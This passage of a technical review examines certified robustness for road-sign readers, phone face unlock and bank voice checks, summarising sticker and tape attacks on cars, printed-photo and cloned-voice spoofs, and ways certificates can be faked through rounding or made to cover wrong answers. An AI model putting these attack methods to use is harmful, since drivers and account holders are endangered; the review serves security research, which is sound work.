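A certificate with such a huge radius would also be useless, because the victim's genuine recordings are about as far from the attacker's natural voice as the clone is. A system that rejected everything within that distance of the attacker's voice would reject the victim too. A mask that looks just like the victim creates the same problem, because no classifier can accept one picture and reject another that is practically identical. Only information from another source, such as a depth sensor, a check for signs of life or a second login factor, can separate them.

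### Norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They acknowledge the objection that norm limits are too weak, because real attackers don't respect them, and also too strong, because they allow for an attacker who controls every pixel. They reply that robustness within a norm is a "minimal requirement" for using a model where security matters, and was never meant as a full defence. They argue that a change too small to notice carries no meaning, so a model that changes its answer because of one must be relying on something irrelevant to the task. They add that nobody can formally define which pictures look alike to a person, so a proof has to use some simpler set.

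Whether norm robustness is a minimum requirement depends on the attacker. The reply is convincing for attackers who can inject a digital image or recording, because they control every value. It is less convincing for attackers who use stickers, because they cannot make a faint change across the whole picture. A classifier could therefore be provably safe against stickers without being norm-robust.

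The requirement is useful as a screening test mainly when a model fails it. The binarized sign networks in the verification competition changed their answers when pixel values shifted by a single step, and a manufacturer would have good reason to reject them on that basis alone. A pass is much less informative, because a classifier certified at 0.58 on every image might withstand the 5 by 5 patch or fail completely. The patch is 7.5 times larger than the largest change the proof covers.

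Present certificates don't fully meet even the minimum aim of ruling out every change that people cannot notice. An audio certificate would have to cover the inaudible attack at 57 dB, but the best median figure above stops at 66 dB. The image radius of 0.58 also falls short, though by less. It covers a uniform shift of 2.7 steps, while researchers often use a shift of 8 steps, which has a norm of 1.74, as the limit for barely visible changes.

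Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that training for norm robustness can improve resistance to other kinds of change. If this holds for road signs, certified training would be worthwhile even against changes the certificate doesn't cover. The sign experiments above don't show whether it does, because none included a network trained for certification. MohajerAnsari and colleagues have published their code, so somebody could run the same shadow, light and sticker attacks on a smoothed classifier trained with noise and on a Lipschitz-bounded network, and compare both with an ordinarily trained network.

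## What tests of products on sale have found

Most published attacks on sign recognition failed when researchers tried them on cars people can buy. Phones did much worse. An ordinary printed photograph unlocked about two-thirds of the models in the latest consumer tests. Cloned voices have passed several banks' telephone identity checks, though the evidence is only a handful of trials by journalists. No car maker, phone maker or bank appears to have said publicly that it uses a certified classifier, so all this evidence concerns products without one.

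### Three hiding attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars made by best-selling US brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. They keep the models secret by agreement with the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five combinations of car and sign type.

They tried three published hiding attacks on each pair: RP2 (the sticker attack described earlier) and two later ones, SIB and FTE. They designed the stickers against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without access to the cars' own networks. Across the five pairs, this gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and pair.

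For each combination, the team drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. They ran the tests on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit on passing the sign.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid the stop sign in all three runs. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tried the attacks on other research models. With unaltered signs, the cars showed the right sign in all 15 runs.

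The results in the original papers were a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE had the highest published success rate, 89.8%, and its developers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. RP2 had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, but was one of the two attacks that worked. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on research models, so errors in the rebuilt versions probably don't explain the failures.

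The average success rate of 6.67% could falsely reassure a manufacturer, because the risk seems to be concentrated in particular cars and signs. Two of the six sticker designs worked every time against the vulnerable car's stop-sign function, and none worked against the other four combinations of car and sign function. An attacker who knows the victim's car can rent the same model, try all six designs and keep the best.

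Three runs per attack is also a small sample. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time, so one or two of the 28 failures might be attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

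### Spatial memorisation

Part of the explanation is a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

The team discovered this by showing each parked car a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hiding it, waiting 20 to 60 seconds and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, never did.

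Storing detected signs in memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. An attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it, while one that plants a false sign has to work only once.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Divide the approach into m moments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let fⱼ be the chance that the attack works at moment j. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

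hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

Over ten independent moments in an approach, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign throughout in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment plants a false sign at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the camera sees nearly the same scene from one moment to the next. If the outcome depended only on something that stays fixed during the approach, such as the weather, the attack would work at all ten moments or at none, and the success rates would stay at 90% for hiding and 10% for appearing. Errors can also depend on distance. An attack that works at nine distances and always fails at the tenth averages 90% but never hides the sign throughout the approach. In the car tests, every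 combination gave the same result in all three runs, which fits attacks that reliably work or reliably fail better than it fits independent chance at each moment.

Wang and colleagues also printed the attacks and tested them outdoors against research models at distances of up to 30 metres. They used the formula to estimate success over a whole approach at 25 to 35 mph. The table gives the results for a stop sign, first for an attacker with full knowledge of the model and then for one who designed the attack against a different model.

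| Hiding attack | Per frame, full knowledge | Whole approach, full knowledge | Per frame, different model | Whole approach, different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE shows how a hiding attack can fail if the sign remains detectable at even one range of distances. With full knowledge, the attack hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. A car that remembers signs would therefore have stored this one before coming within 5 metres.

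SIB also has an appearing version. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, this version worked on individual frames only about a third as often as the hiding version, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 87.6%. Against different models, that estimate was 64.2%, about five times the rate for hiding. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, although their analysis suggests that appearing attacks are more dangerous.

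For attacks designed against a different model, the estimated success rate over a car's whole approach to a sign averages 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.67% measured on the cars. Much of the apparent gap between research models and products therefore comes from comparing success per frame with success per approach. Memory can't explain the whole gap, because the car without it resisted all six stop-sign designs, and the only car that any design fooled had it.

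The low test speed probably helped the cars too. At 5 mph a car takes 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, and at 35 mph it takes less than 2. If the car needs a full second to store a sign, it gets about 13 chances to do so at the lower speed and 2 at the higher one. By the same formula, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would succeed in 24% of slow approaches and 82% of fast ones. The test needs to be repeated at road speed before 6.67% can be treated as typical.

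### Memory and frame-by-frame certificates

A certificate covers one picture, but a car with memory acts on a sequence of pictures. A proof at one moment is enough against a hiding attack, because the car keeps the sign in memory from then on. Defending against an appearing attack requires proof, at every moment, that the system detects nothing. The next table gives the chance of meeting each requirement over ten independent moments.

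| Share of moments certified | Certified at least once | Certified all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99% |

The first row uses the best certified accuracy against a patch on German signs. On this optimistic calculation, 60% would be ample protection against hiding and almost no guarantee against false signs. (The attacker would not necessarily win the other 99.4% of the time.)

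Certificates for successive frames are unlikely to fail independently, though, because masks that hide a speed limit's digits in one frame will hide them in the next. The 60% figure also excludes the detector. And if the car takes up to a second to store a sign, one certified frame out of 30 may not be enough.

False signs are a more fundamental problem for double masking. Appearing attacks usually use a poster as big as a whole sign, and a mask large enough to cover the poster would also cover a real sign, so the proof cannot distinguish between them.

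A simpler protection is to store a sign only after detecting it several times. If the car waited for three detections in ten moments, the appearing attack in the example would succeed 7% of the time instead of 65%. But the hiding attack would succeed 93% of the time instead of 35%, because one or two detections would no longer be enough for the car to store the sign. The designer has to decide which error is worse. A false stop sign on a fast road might well be more dangerous than a missed one if the car brakes by itself, but the missed sign may be more dangerous if the car only displays signs.

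### Tape on a speed-limit sign

In the best-known attack on a production car, researchers at the security company McAfee made Teslas from 2016 misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They designed four stickers to fool their own webcam-based classifier, put them on the sign and drove the cars towards it. They then removed the stickers one by one and found that extending the middle bar of the 3 with a single strip of black electrical tape, about 2 inches long, was enough.

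The misreading also made the car start accelerating towards 85 mph when the driver switched on a cruise control that could take its target speed from the sign. The researchers braked well before the car reached that speed. Beene (2020) reported the result that February in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*.

The Teslas in McAfee's experiment were already old. Their cameras came from the supplier Mobileye, whose systems Tesla had stopped using in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with the newest Mobileye camera, which did not seem to be vulnerable, though McAfee describes that testing as very limited. The experiment shows that a trivial alteration once changed the speed of a car on sale, but it is weak evidence about cars sold today.

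The tape is small enough for a patch certificate to cover. Its 2 inches span a twelfth of the width of a standard 24-inch US sign, while the 5 by 5 patch considered earlier spans almost a sixth of the width of a 32-pixel image. But the tape was on the only digit that distinguishes 35 from 85, which is where masks make a sign hardest to certify.

The effect of memory on such an attack depends on which reading the car keeps. Wang and colleagues point out that if a later reading can't replace an earlier one, the outcome depends on what the car reads when it is farthest from the sign. If a later reading can replace an earlier one, the speed limit depends on the last reading before the car passes the sign. A certificate would matter most for the reading the car keeps, and an outsider doesn't know which one that is.

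### Errors on unaltered signs

A manufacturer deciding how much effort to put into preventing attacks would want to compare them with ordinary errors, but there seem to be no public figures on how often cars misread unaltered signs. Menon explains that sign reading can fail when something covers the sign or the camera, but gives no error rate. The 15 correct runs in Wang and colleagues' test took place in sunshine with clean signs, and are compatible with a true error rate as high as 18%.

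Carmakers must have better data, since EU approval includes a 400 km drive. Publishing each model's score would cost little and would help readers compare the attack results with everyday errors. If a car shows the wrong limit on one road in 20 because of glare, dirt or a sign meant for a side road, fixing that would probably improve safety more than any robustness certificate.

### Phones and printed photographs

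There is much more evidence on face unlock, because consumer groups routinely try to unlock the phones they review with a photograph of the owner. The newest figures are in TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026), which reports results from the Dutch Consumentenbond, and Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, which summarises more than three years of tests by Which?, a British group. The Star (2019) and Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* give earlier results from the same two groups.

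| Group and phones tested | Number tested | Unlocked by a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, reported in January 2019 | 110 | 42 (38%) |
| Which?, first results since August 2022 | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Which?, since October 2022 | 208 | 133 (64%) |
| Consumentenbond, since June 2023 and still on sale in July 2026 | 133 | 92 (69%) |

Phones have not become safe, but these numbers don't show that they have got worse. The groups choose which models to test, and a year with more cheap phones will have more failures. The failure rate in Which?'s tests rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell to 63% in 2025. The two groups' latest results also overlap, since some models, such as the OnePlus 15, failed in both.

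The usual explanation is that an ordinary camera takes a flat picture, so a photograph of a face produces much the same image as the face itself. Apple's Face ID instead projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to measure its depth, and no photograph has unlocked it in these tests. A phone can also pass without a depth sensor. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 passed with an ordinary camera, as did Samsung's Galaxy S26 range, although the S25 range had failed. Price is a poor guide, since the €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra failed the Consumentenbond's test.

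A pass shows only that a printed photo did not unlock the phone, not that a mask or video would also fail. Neither group's summary gives the number of attempts per phone, so nobody can convert the results into the rates that certification schemes use. A certificate of robustness to small changes in the picture would not have prevented the failures, because the photograph really does show the owner.

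Reports conflict on whether a photo can trick the face unlock on Apple's latest phone, the iPhone Duo. The phone lacks the sensors for Face ID, and in November 2026 Apple added a camera-only face unlock to a test version of its software. AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) said that a photo could not trick it. Three days later, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *博主实测翻车* (2026) reported that a blogger had published a video of a photo tricking it. Neither is a controlled test, and the feature may change before its general release.

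### Bank voice checks and cloned speech

For voice logins, the public evidence comes mostly from journalists calling their own banks. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes a BBC test from November 2024. An expert cloned Vahl's voice from a radio interview and made it say "my voice is my password", the phrase her banks use. The recording passed the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. It worked through studio loudspeakers in the office and through a basic iPad speaker at home.

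Vahl called from her registered phone number, so a thief would have needed her unlocked phone as well as the voice clone. She heard account information, which a fraudster could use to gain a victim's trust, but did not try to move money. Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID, and both banks said they use further checks.

American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that journalists at Vice and The Wall Street Journal had already got past bank voice checks with cloned voices in 2023. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* reports that a Guardian Australia journalist had also cloned a voice from four minutes of speech and used it to pass the phone check protecting Australian government accounts.

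These trials prove that the attack is possible, and Vahl's evidence suggests that it takes little equipment. They can't show how often it works, because each involved one customer and very few calls, and a reporter whose clone was rejected would have had less reason to publish. The number of attempts in the Australian case is unknown.

Larger studies don't measure bank logins directly. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested commercial speaker-verification platforms with cloned voices of Mandarin speakers and found that the platforms gave only partial protection. It also found that synthetic-speech detectors performed poorly on synthesis methods that were not in their training data. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* cites penetration tests (attacks by hired experts on a live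 system, with its owner's permission) that got past banks' voice checks with widely available cloning tools.

The main result in the products' favor is older. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) recorded ten volunteers and cloned their voices with two commercial services. None of the clones made in the services' "instant" mode woke Siri or Samsung's Bixby on the owner's phone. This result covers only the short phrase that wakes an assistant. Cloning has also improved a great deal in the three years since, so I expect the phones would do worse if the test were repeated today.

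### Injected deepfakes

Evidence on injection attacks shows that criminals have the tools but not how well those tools work. Okunytė (2026), in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*, describes software that makes fake photos and videos appear as a live camera feed during an identity check. ("KYC", or "know your customer", is the industry's name for such checks.)

No official body seems to publish how often injected deepfakes get through named products. The 80,000 attempts on ID.me mentioned earlier include only those the company detected. A bank choosing a supplier therefore has to rely on its own tests or the supplier's claims.

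### Safeguards around the classifier

Most of the protections in products lie outside the classifier. In a car, the obvious one is a map, although it would help less at roadworks, where the camera is supposed to detect new temporary limits.

Maps did not affect Wang and colleagues' results, because the researchers had just put up the test signs on a car park roof and no map listed them. For 12 of the 13 brands they could confirm use cameras to read signs, they found no evidence on websites or in manuals that the car combined the camera with any other source. Carmakers may combine sources without mentioning it, but it would be unwise to assume that every car with a sign-reading camera also uses a map.

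A car can also compare several classifiers. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three different networks and tested them on stored sign images altered by two standard attacks. The combination resisted the attacks better than single networks did.

The voting method can change the result. Suppose one network is fooled and gives 85 mph a probability of 95%, while the other two correctly give 35 mph probabilities of 70% and 65%. A simple majority vote picks 35. Averaging the probabilities picks 85, by 53% to 47%, because the fooled network's probability is so high. Gao and colleagues use a weighted average in which networks prone to dangerous mistakes count for less. If the fooled network had a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, 35 would win by 55% to 45%.

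Voting helps only if the networks fail on different pictures, and three networks trained on the same photographs may well share the same weakness.

The first defence in a login system is usually a liveness check, which looks for signs that a living person is in front of the sensor. It might measure depth, look for the texture of paper or ask the user to move. These checks vary widely in quality. The Australian government service advertised liveness detection for its voice system, but the cloned voice passed.

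Limits on unlock attempts work best against fakes that succeed only occasionally, and don't stop a photograph that opens the phone on the first try.

Time limits give a thief less opportunity to unlock a phone. Motorola told Which? that its phones require a code after a restart or after more than four hours without use. On the iPhone Duo, the user must enter a passcode or use a fingerprint if the phone has been locked for more than 45 minutes.

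The most effective protection in the phone tests was probably limiting what a face could unlock. According to Which?'s *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, Android does not let other companies' apps use the weakest kind of face unlock for signing in or confirming important actions. Most UK banking apps ask for a fingerprint or PIN instead, so a thief can't open the bank account with just a photo. The thief can still read messages and email, though, and many services let users reset passwords by email. Apple likewise does not allow its camera-only unlock to be used for payments or stored passwords.

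Banks add a second factor, such as the registered phone number in Vahl's test. The American bank Wells Fargo told KQED that its voice check must be paired with other ways of verifying identity. The fallback for customers who are wrongly rejected needs as much care as the voice check. It is typically a PIN, security questions or a conversation with an agent, which are the weaknesses that voice logins were supposed to remove.

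### The absence of certified products

Manufacturers keep their systems secret, so we cannot be sure that no product already contains a certified classifier. Wang and colleagues, for example, could not find out which networks their four cars used. But a company that had a certified classifier would have good reason to advertise it, and none of the makers that answered Which? or the BBC mentioned a proof. They pointed instead to warnings, PINs, fingerprints and extra checks. Google's Pixel phones reached Android's highest security class by passing tests, not through a proof.

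Nobody has compared a certified product with an ordinary one in the field. For cars, researchers could make part of this comparison without a manufacturer's help. They could film approaches to Wang and colleagues' six stop-sign designs at road speed, run a certified sign reader and an ordinary one on the same video, and count the approaches on which each would have stored the right sign.

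## How a valid certificate can still mislead

A mathematically valid proof can fail on a computer that rounds its numbers, but this is easy to fix. A correct certificate can also accompany a wrong answer, because it covers only small changes to the picture the system received, and an attacker may already have changed that picture by much more. This problem is harder to fix, though two methods published in October 2026 reduce it for attacks of limited size. A system can also refuse to answer without a certificate, but refusals burden drivers and users, and attackers can cause them.

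### Rounding errors

The proofs described earlier treat pixel values and scores as exact numbers, but a computer typically stores a number to about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this rounding can make randomized smoothing certify a radius that is far too large.

The paper's simplest example has a single input value and noise of σ = 0.5. At the value 210/255, or about 0.82, the base model output 1 on practically all 100,000 noisy copies, giving a certified radius of 1.26. But the smoothed classifier output 0 at the value 0, which is 0.82 away and therefore inside that radius.

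The base model in this example can often use rounding errors to identify which starting value a noisy number came from. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding noise of 0.0123 to 0.824 gives 0.8363, which the computer rounds to 0.836. Adding the same noise to 0 gives 0.0123, which needs no rounding. The model subtracts 0.824 from the number it receives, adds it back and checks whether the number has changed. 0.836 stays the same, but 0.0123 becomes 0.012 because the subtraction gives −0.8117, which the computer rounds to −0.812.

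Smoothing works only if noisy copies of two similar pictures are hard to tell apart. Rounding undermines this most in large pictures, where thousands of values can each carry a trace of the original picture. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, Voráček and Hein describe pairs that differ by at most 2/255 in any value. The chance that a noisy copy of one picture could also have come from the other is at most about 1 in 5 million.

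A dishonest manufacturer could use rounding errors to fake a test result. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, sorted into two classes instead of the usual ten. Smoothing certified all 1,000 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every one had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier recognised the test pictures from traces left by rounding. A company could combine it with an ordinary network for all other pictures, so that the product behaved normally outside the test. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and cut their emissions for it. An authority that accepts certified accuracy as evidence should therefore use test images that the manufacturer has never seen.

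One way to prevent rounding errors is to draw each noisy pixel directly from a list of whole pixel steps, with probabilities computed in advance to high precision, so the computer has no sum to round. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with this repair and 60.2% without it. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that rounding had not noticeably inflated the results of networks that weren't designed to exploit it.

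The repair added only 0.05 seconds to the 9.82 seconds per picture because it reused the same noise for every picture. With fresh noise each time, a certificate took 31.7 seconds. Reusing noise is fine for a test set, but in a product, an attacker who learned the noise could search for pictures on which that sample of noise gives a misleading vote.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked other kinds of certificate. In their tests on neural networks, they changed pictures of handwritten digits just enough to change the network's answer, then used a verification program to check whether a change of that size was safe. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 pictures (16%) on an ordinary small network. Another verifier, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) on a network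 with a single hidden neuron.

These percentages overstate how serious the errors are. Jin and colleagues measured the changes to these pictures with ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so some changes may have been slightly larger than the certified radius. For linear classifiers, they also ran a stricter test that counted an attack only if its exact size was provably within the radius, and the highest success rate on digits fell from 23% to 0.16%. In one example, the radius was wrong only in the thirteenth decimal place. An attacker gains practically nothing from an error that small, because the certificate never covered changes slightly larger than the radius.

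Rounding errors grow with the number of operations, so reporting a slightly smaller radius does not reliably correct for them. In one contrived linear model with extreme values, the error reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic, in which the computer tracks a lower and an upper limit for every result and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers from about 50% to zero.

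They also report fooling smoothed classifiers on up to 21% of digits. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect that in some of these cases the wrong answer won the vote by chance. The attack tried many candidates and apparently didn't check whether the wrong answer's lead was statistically significant.

The other methods look less exposed to rounding errors. Voráček and Hein expect these errors to be very small and easy to track in Lipschitz-bounded networks. Double masking depends on two masked pictures being identical, not on a calculated distance, so it needs only a network that always gives the same answer to the same picture.

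### Certified answers that are wrong

A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input for which the model gives a different answer. Cullen and colleagues point out that researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is true only if the original input is clean and the model reads it correctly. If the model's original answer is wrong, the nearest input with a different answer may be one the model reads correctly.

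Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign before a car arrives, and the smoothed classifier reads 99% of the noisy copies as "speed limit 80". With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.58. The certificate is correct, since changing the picture of the stickered sign by up to 0.58 will not change the answer. But the sticker changed the picture by about 4.33, as in the example in the section on physical attacks, so the picture of the clean sign lies far outside the certified region. The certificate also guarantees that camera noise within that radius will not restore the correct reading, which helps the attacker.

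Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, deliberately produced valid but misleading certificates. Their Shadow Attack searches for a change to an image that makes the model give the same wrong answer on hundreds of noisy copies. It allows changes with a large norm but penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in average colour and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting change looks like soft patches of light and shade.

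The less restricted form of the attack found an adversarial example for every picture on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. The table compares the average certified radii of the original and attacked pictures.

| Pictures | σ | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
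| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images had larger certified radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found stronger certificates.

On CIFAR-10, a defender could not block these attacks by requiring a larger certified radius. At σ = 0.12, the radii of attacked pictures clustered tightly around 0.22, so with a minimum of 0.2 the defender would accept nearly all of them and reject more than half of the unaltered pictures.

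The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8 steps, the larger networks misread and certified about 33% of attacked pictures, while they correctly read and certified about 29% of unaltered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues note that all these certificates remain technically correct. The attack altered stored pictures, so the results apply most directly to injection attacks. A physical attack would need a printed sign or a lamp that produces the same smooth pattern through a camera.

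### Certifying pictures that may already carry a patch

When a car uses double masking to check pictures on the road, the defence can return the right answer for an attacked picture but fail to certify it. The usual check requires the same answer for the unmasked picture and for every pair of masks. Suppose the clean picture would have passed, and a patch then changes the model's answer. Any mask that covers the patch restores the original answer, so the answers disagree and the check fails. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this always happens.

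MRCert overcomes this by using different numbers of masks for different inputs. Simplified, its check has two parts:

1. If the answer stays the same under every combination of three masks, return it with a certificate.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose answer stays the same whichever three further masks the system adds. If there is one, return that answer with a certificate.

The second part is for pictures that already carry a patch, which the first mask removes. The proof then has to cover every picture that differs from the received one in a single patch-sized area. This set includes the clean original, so a certified answer must be the answer the system would have given for the original. The set also includes pictures with a second patch, which is why the method needs so many masks.

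The guarantee assumes that the received picture is either clean or contains one square patch of limited size, and that the model classifies the clean picture correctly. The table gives the ImageNet results in percent.

| Result | Patch covering 0.5% of the picture | Patch covering 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures read correctly | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Clean pictures read correctly and certified | 57.8 | 39.5 |
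| Clean pictures guaranteed to stay correct and certified after any one patch | 38.7 | 15.6 |
| Patched pictures that fooled the unprotected model, read correctly and certified | 35.1 | 24.8 |

The last row comes from an actual attack on 500 pictures and includes only those that the unprotected model misclassified, which are probably harder than average. PatchCURE, a faster relative of double masking, scored zero there, as the proof predicts. However, PatchCURE classified more of the patched pictures correctly, with 67.6% against 62.4% for the smaller patch and 62.2% against 49.0% for the larger one. A designer has to choose between getting more correct answers and knowing which answers to trust.

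Zhou and colleagues did not test road signs, where the extra masks would probably hurt more. With the grid used on German signs, four masks can hide almost a third of the picture, and two may be enough to hide the digits. That grid also has 66,711 combinations of up to four masks, about 100 times the 666 that ordinary double masking uses. On ImageNet, certification averaged about 2.4 seconds per picture on one graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 34 metres.

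### Detecting attacks with Lipschitz margins

Another approach is to guarantee only that the system refuses every successful attack, without recovering the right answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive this from the margin M, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If an attacker changes x to x′ and the answer flips, then

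M(x′) ≤ √2 L‖x′ − x‖ − M(x),

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The attack first has to close the gap in favour of the right answer and then open one in favour of the wrong answer, and a small change cannot move the scores far enough to make the second gap large. If L is 1 and the attacker can change the picture by at most 0.5, any successful attack has a margin of at most 0.71. A system that refuses every picture with a margin that small will catch them all.

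It will also refuse many honest pictures. For SortNet, a network whose Lipschitz constant is known to be 1, the refusal rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures was:

| Largest attack covered (ℓ2) | Unaltered pictures refused |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

Even these figures may be optimistic. Refusing pictures with small margins is mathematically the same as refusing pictures with a small certified radius, yet Zhang and colleagues report that, at a limit of 0.3, using SortNet's own radius refused 59% of pictures, while their test refused 31.5%. The two calculations presumably use different constants, and the lower rate is safe to use only if its constant is valid for SortNet.

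No useful value of L is known for standard networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each picture by making small test changes to it. On a large ImageNet network, with attacks of up to 0.1, one version of the detector refused every successful attack and only 3.6% of unaltered pictures. The proof covered 63% of those attacks, and the other 37% were refused without a guarantee.

A car's software could not check which of its decisions the proof covers, because the proof's condition depends on the original picture, which only the researchers have. The 63% is therefore a test result and cannot certify a particular answer on the road. The detector's two versions took 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet picture, which is too slow to check every frame but would be acceptable for a login. Zhang and colleagues cite a sticker on a stop sign as an example of the danger, but the largest attack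 they covered on 32 by 32 pixel pictures had a size of 1.0, less than a quarter of the size of the sticker above.

### The cost of refusing to answer

A car that accepts a sign reading only when double masking certifies it would reject its readings of close to 40% of intact signs in any single picture, using the best network tested on German signs. If the car only displays speed limits, each rejection does little harm because the driver can look at the sign. But a display that is often blank is not very useful, and without map data the car would probably fail the EU's test drive.

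When a self-driving car refuses to classify a sign, it still has to act, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a safe stop. If refusals were independent and the car refused 10.5% of intact signs, the lowest rate in the SortNet table, about 89% of trips past 20 signs would include at least one unnecessary stop. Under the same assumption, the car could refuse no more than about one intact sign in 2,000 to keep that to one trip in 100. No certified sign reader comes close to this rate, so the car would need a milder response, such as slowing down and consulting the map.

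The designer also has to make sure the car never treats a refusal as "no sign". If it does, a sticker that only prevents certification has the same effect as a successful hiding attack. A weaker certificate, like the one suggested earlier for speed limits, would also help. If it proves that the sign is either a stop sign or a give-way sign, the car has enough information to slow down.

For a phone user, a refusal usually means typing a PIN. Someone who unlocks a phone 50 times a day and is wrongly rejected 5% of the time types it two or three times a day. If the phone also refused 10% of the remaining attempts because it couldn't certify them, that would rise to about seven, and each entry gives an onlooker another chance to see the PIN. Refusals would also cluster, because a user in poor light or new glasses may be refused every time. Anyone who has forgotten the PIN would then be locked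 out.

It also matters whether a refusal counts as a failed attempt. If refusals count, several in a row could trigger the delays that NIST requires, even though nobody has attacked the phone. If they don't, an attacker can keep presenting altered pictures and learn from seeing which ones the system refuses.

### Refusals caused by an attacker

An attacker can sometimes cause a refusal with a much smaller change than a wrong answer would require. With smoothing or a Lipschitz-bounded network, changing a picture by some amount lowers its certified radius by at most that amount, apart from sampling error. Suppose a picture has a certified radius of 0.58 and the system refuses any picture whose radius is below 0.5. An attacker needs a change larger than 0.58 to change the answer, but a change just over 0.08 might be enough to make the system refuse.

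A system that must keep answering under attack needs a certified radius twice the attacker's limit. If a picture is certified to 1.0, an attacker limited to 0.5 can neither change the answer nor push the radius below 0.5. In one of Voráček and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, the network correctly classified and certified 50.2% of pictures at radius 0.5 but only 33.8% at radius 1.0. An attacker could therefore make a system that requires a radius of 0.5 refuse up to about a third of the pictures it normally accepts. Most publications report only the certified accuracy before an attack, which is less relevant for a system that checks inputs in use.

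An attacker who wants to make a road sign unreadable can cover it, so a refusal attack gives them little new unless cars stop whenever they refuse to classify a sign. In that case, one sticker that human drivers would barely notice could halt every such car on a busy road.

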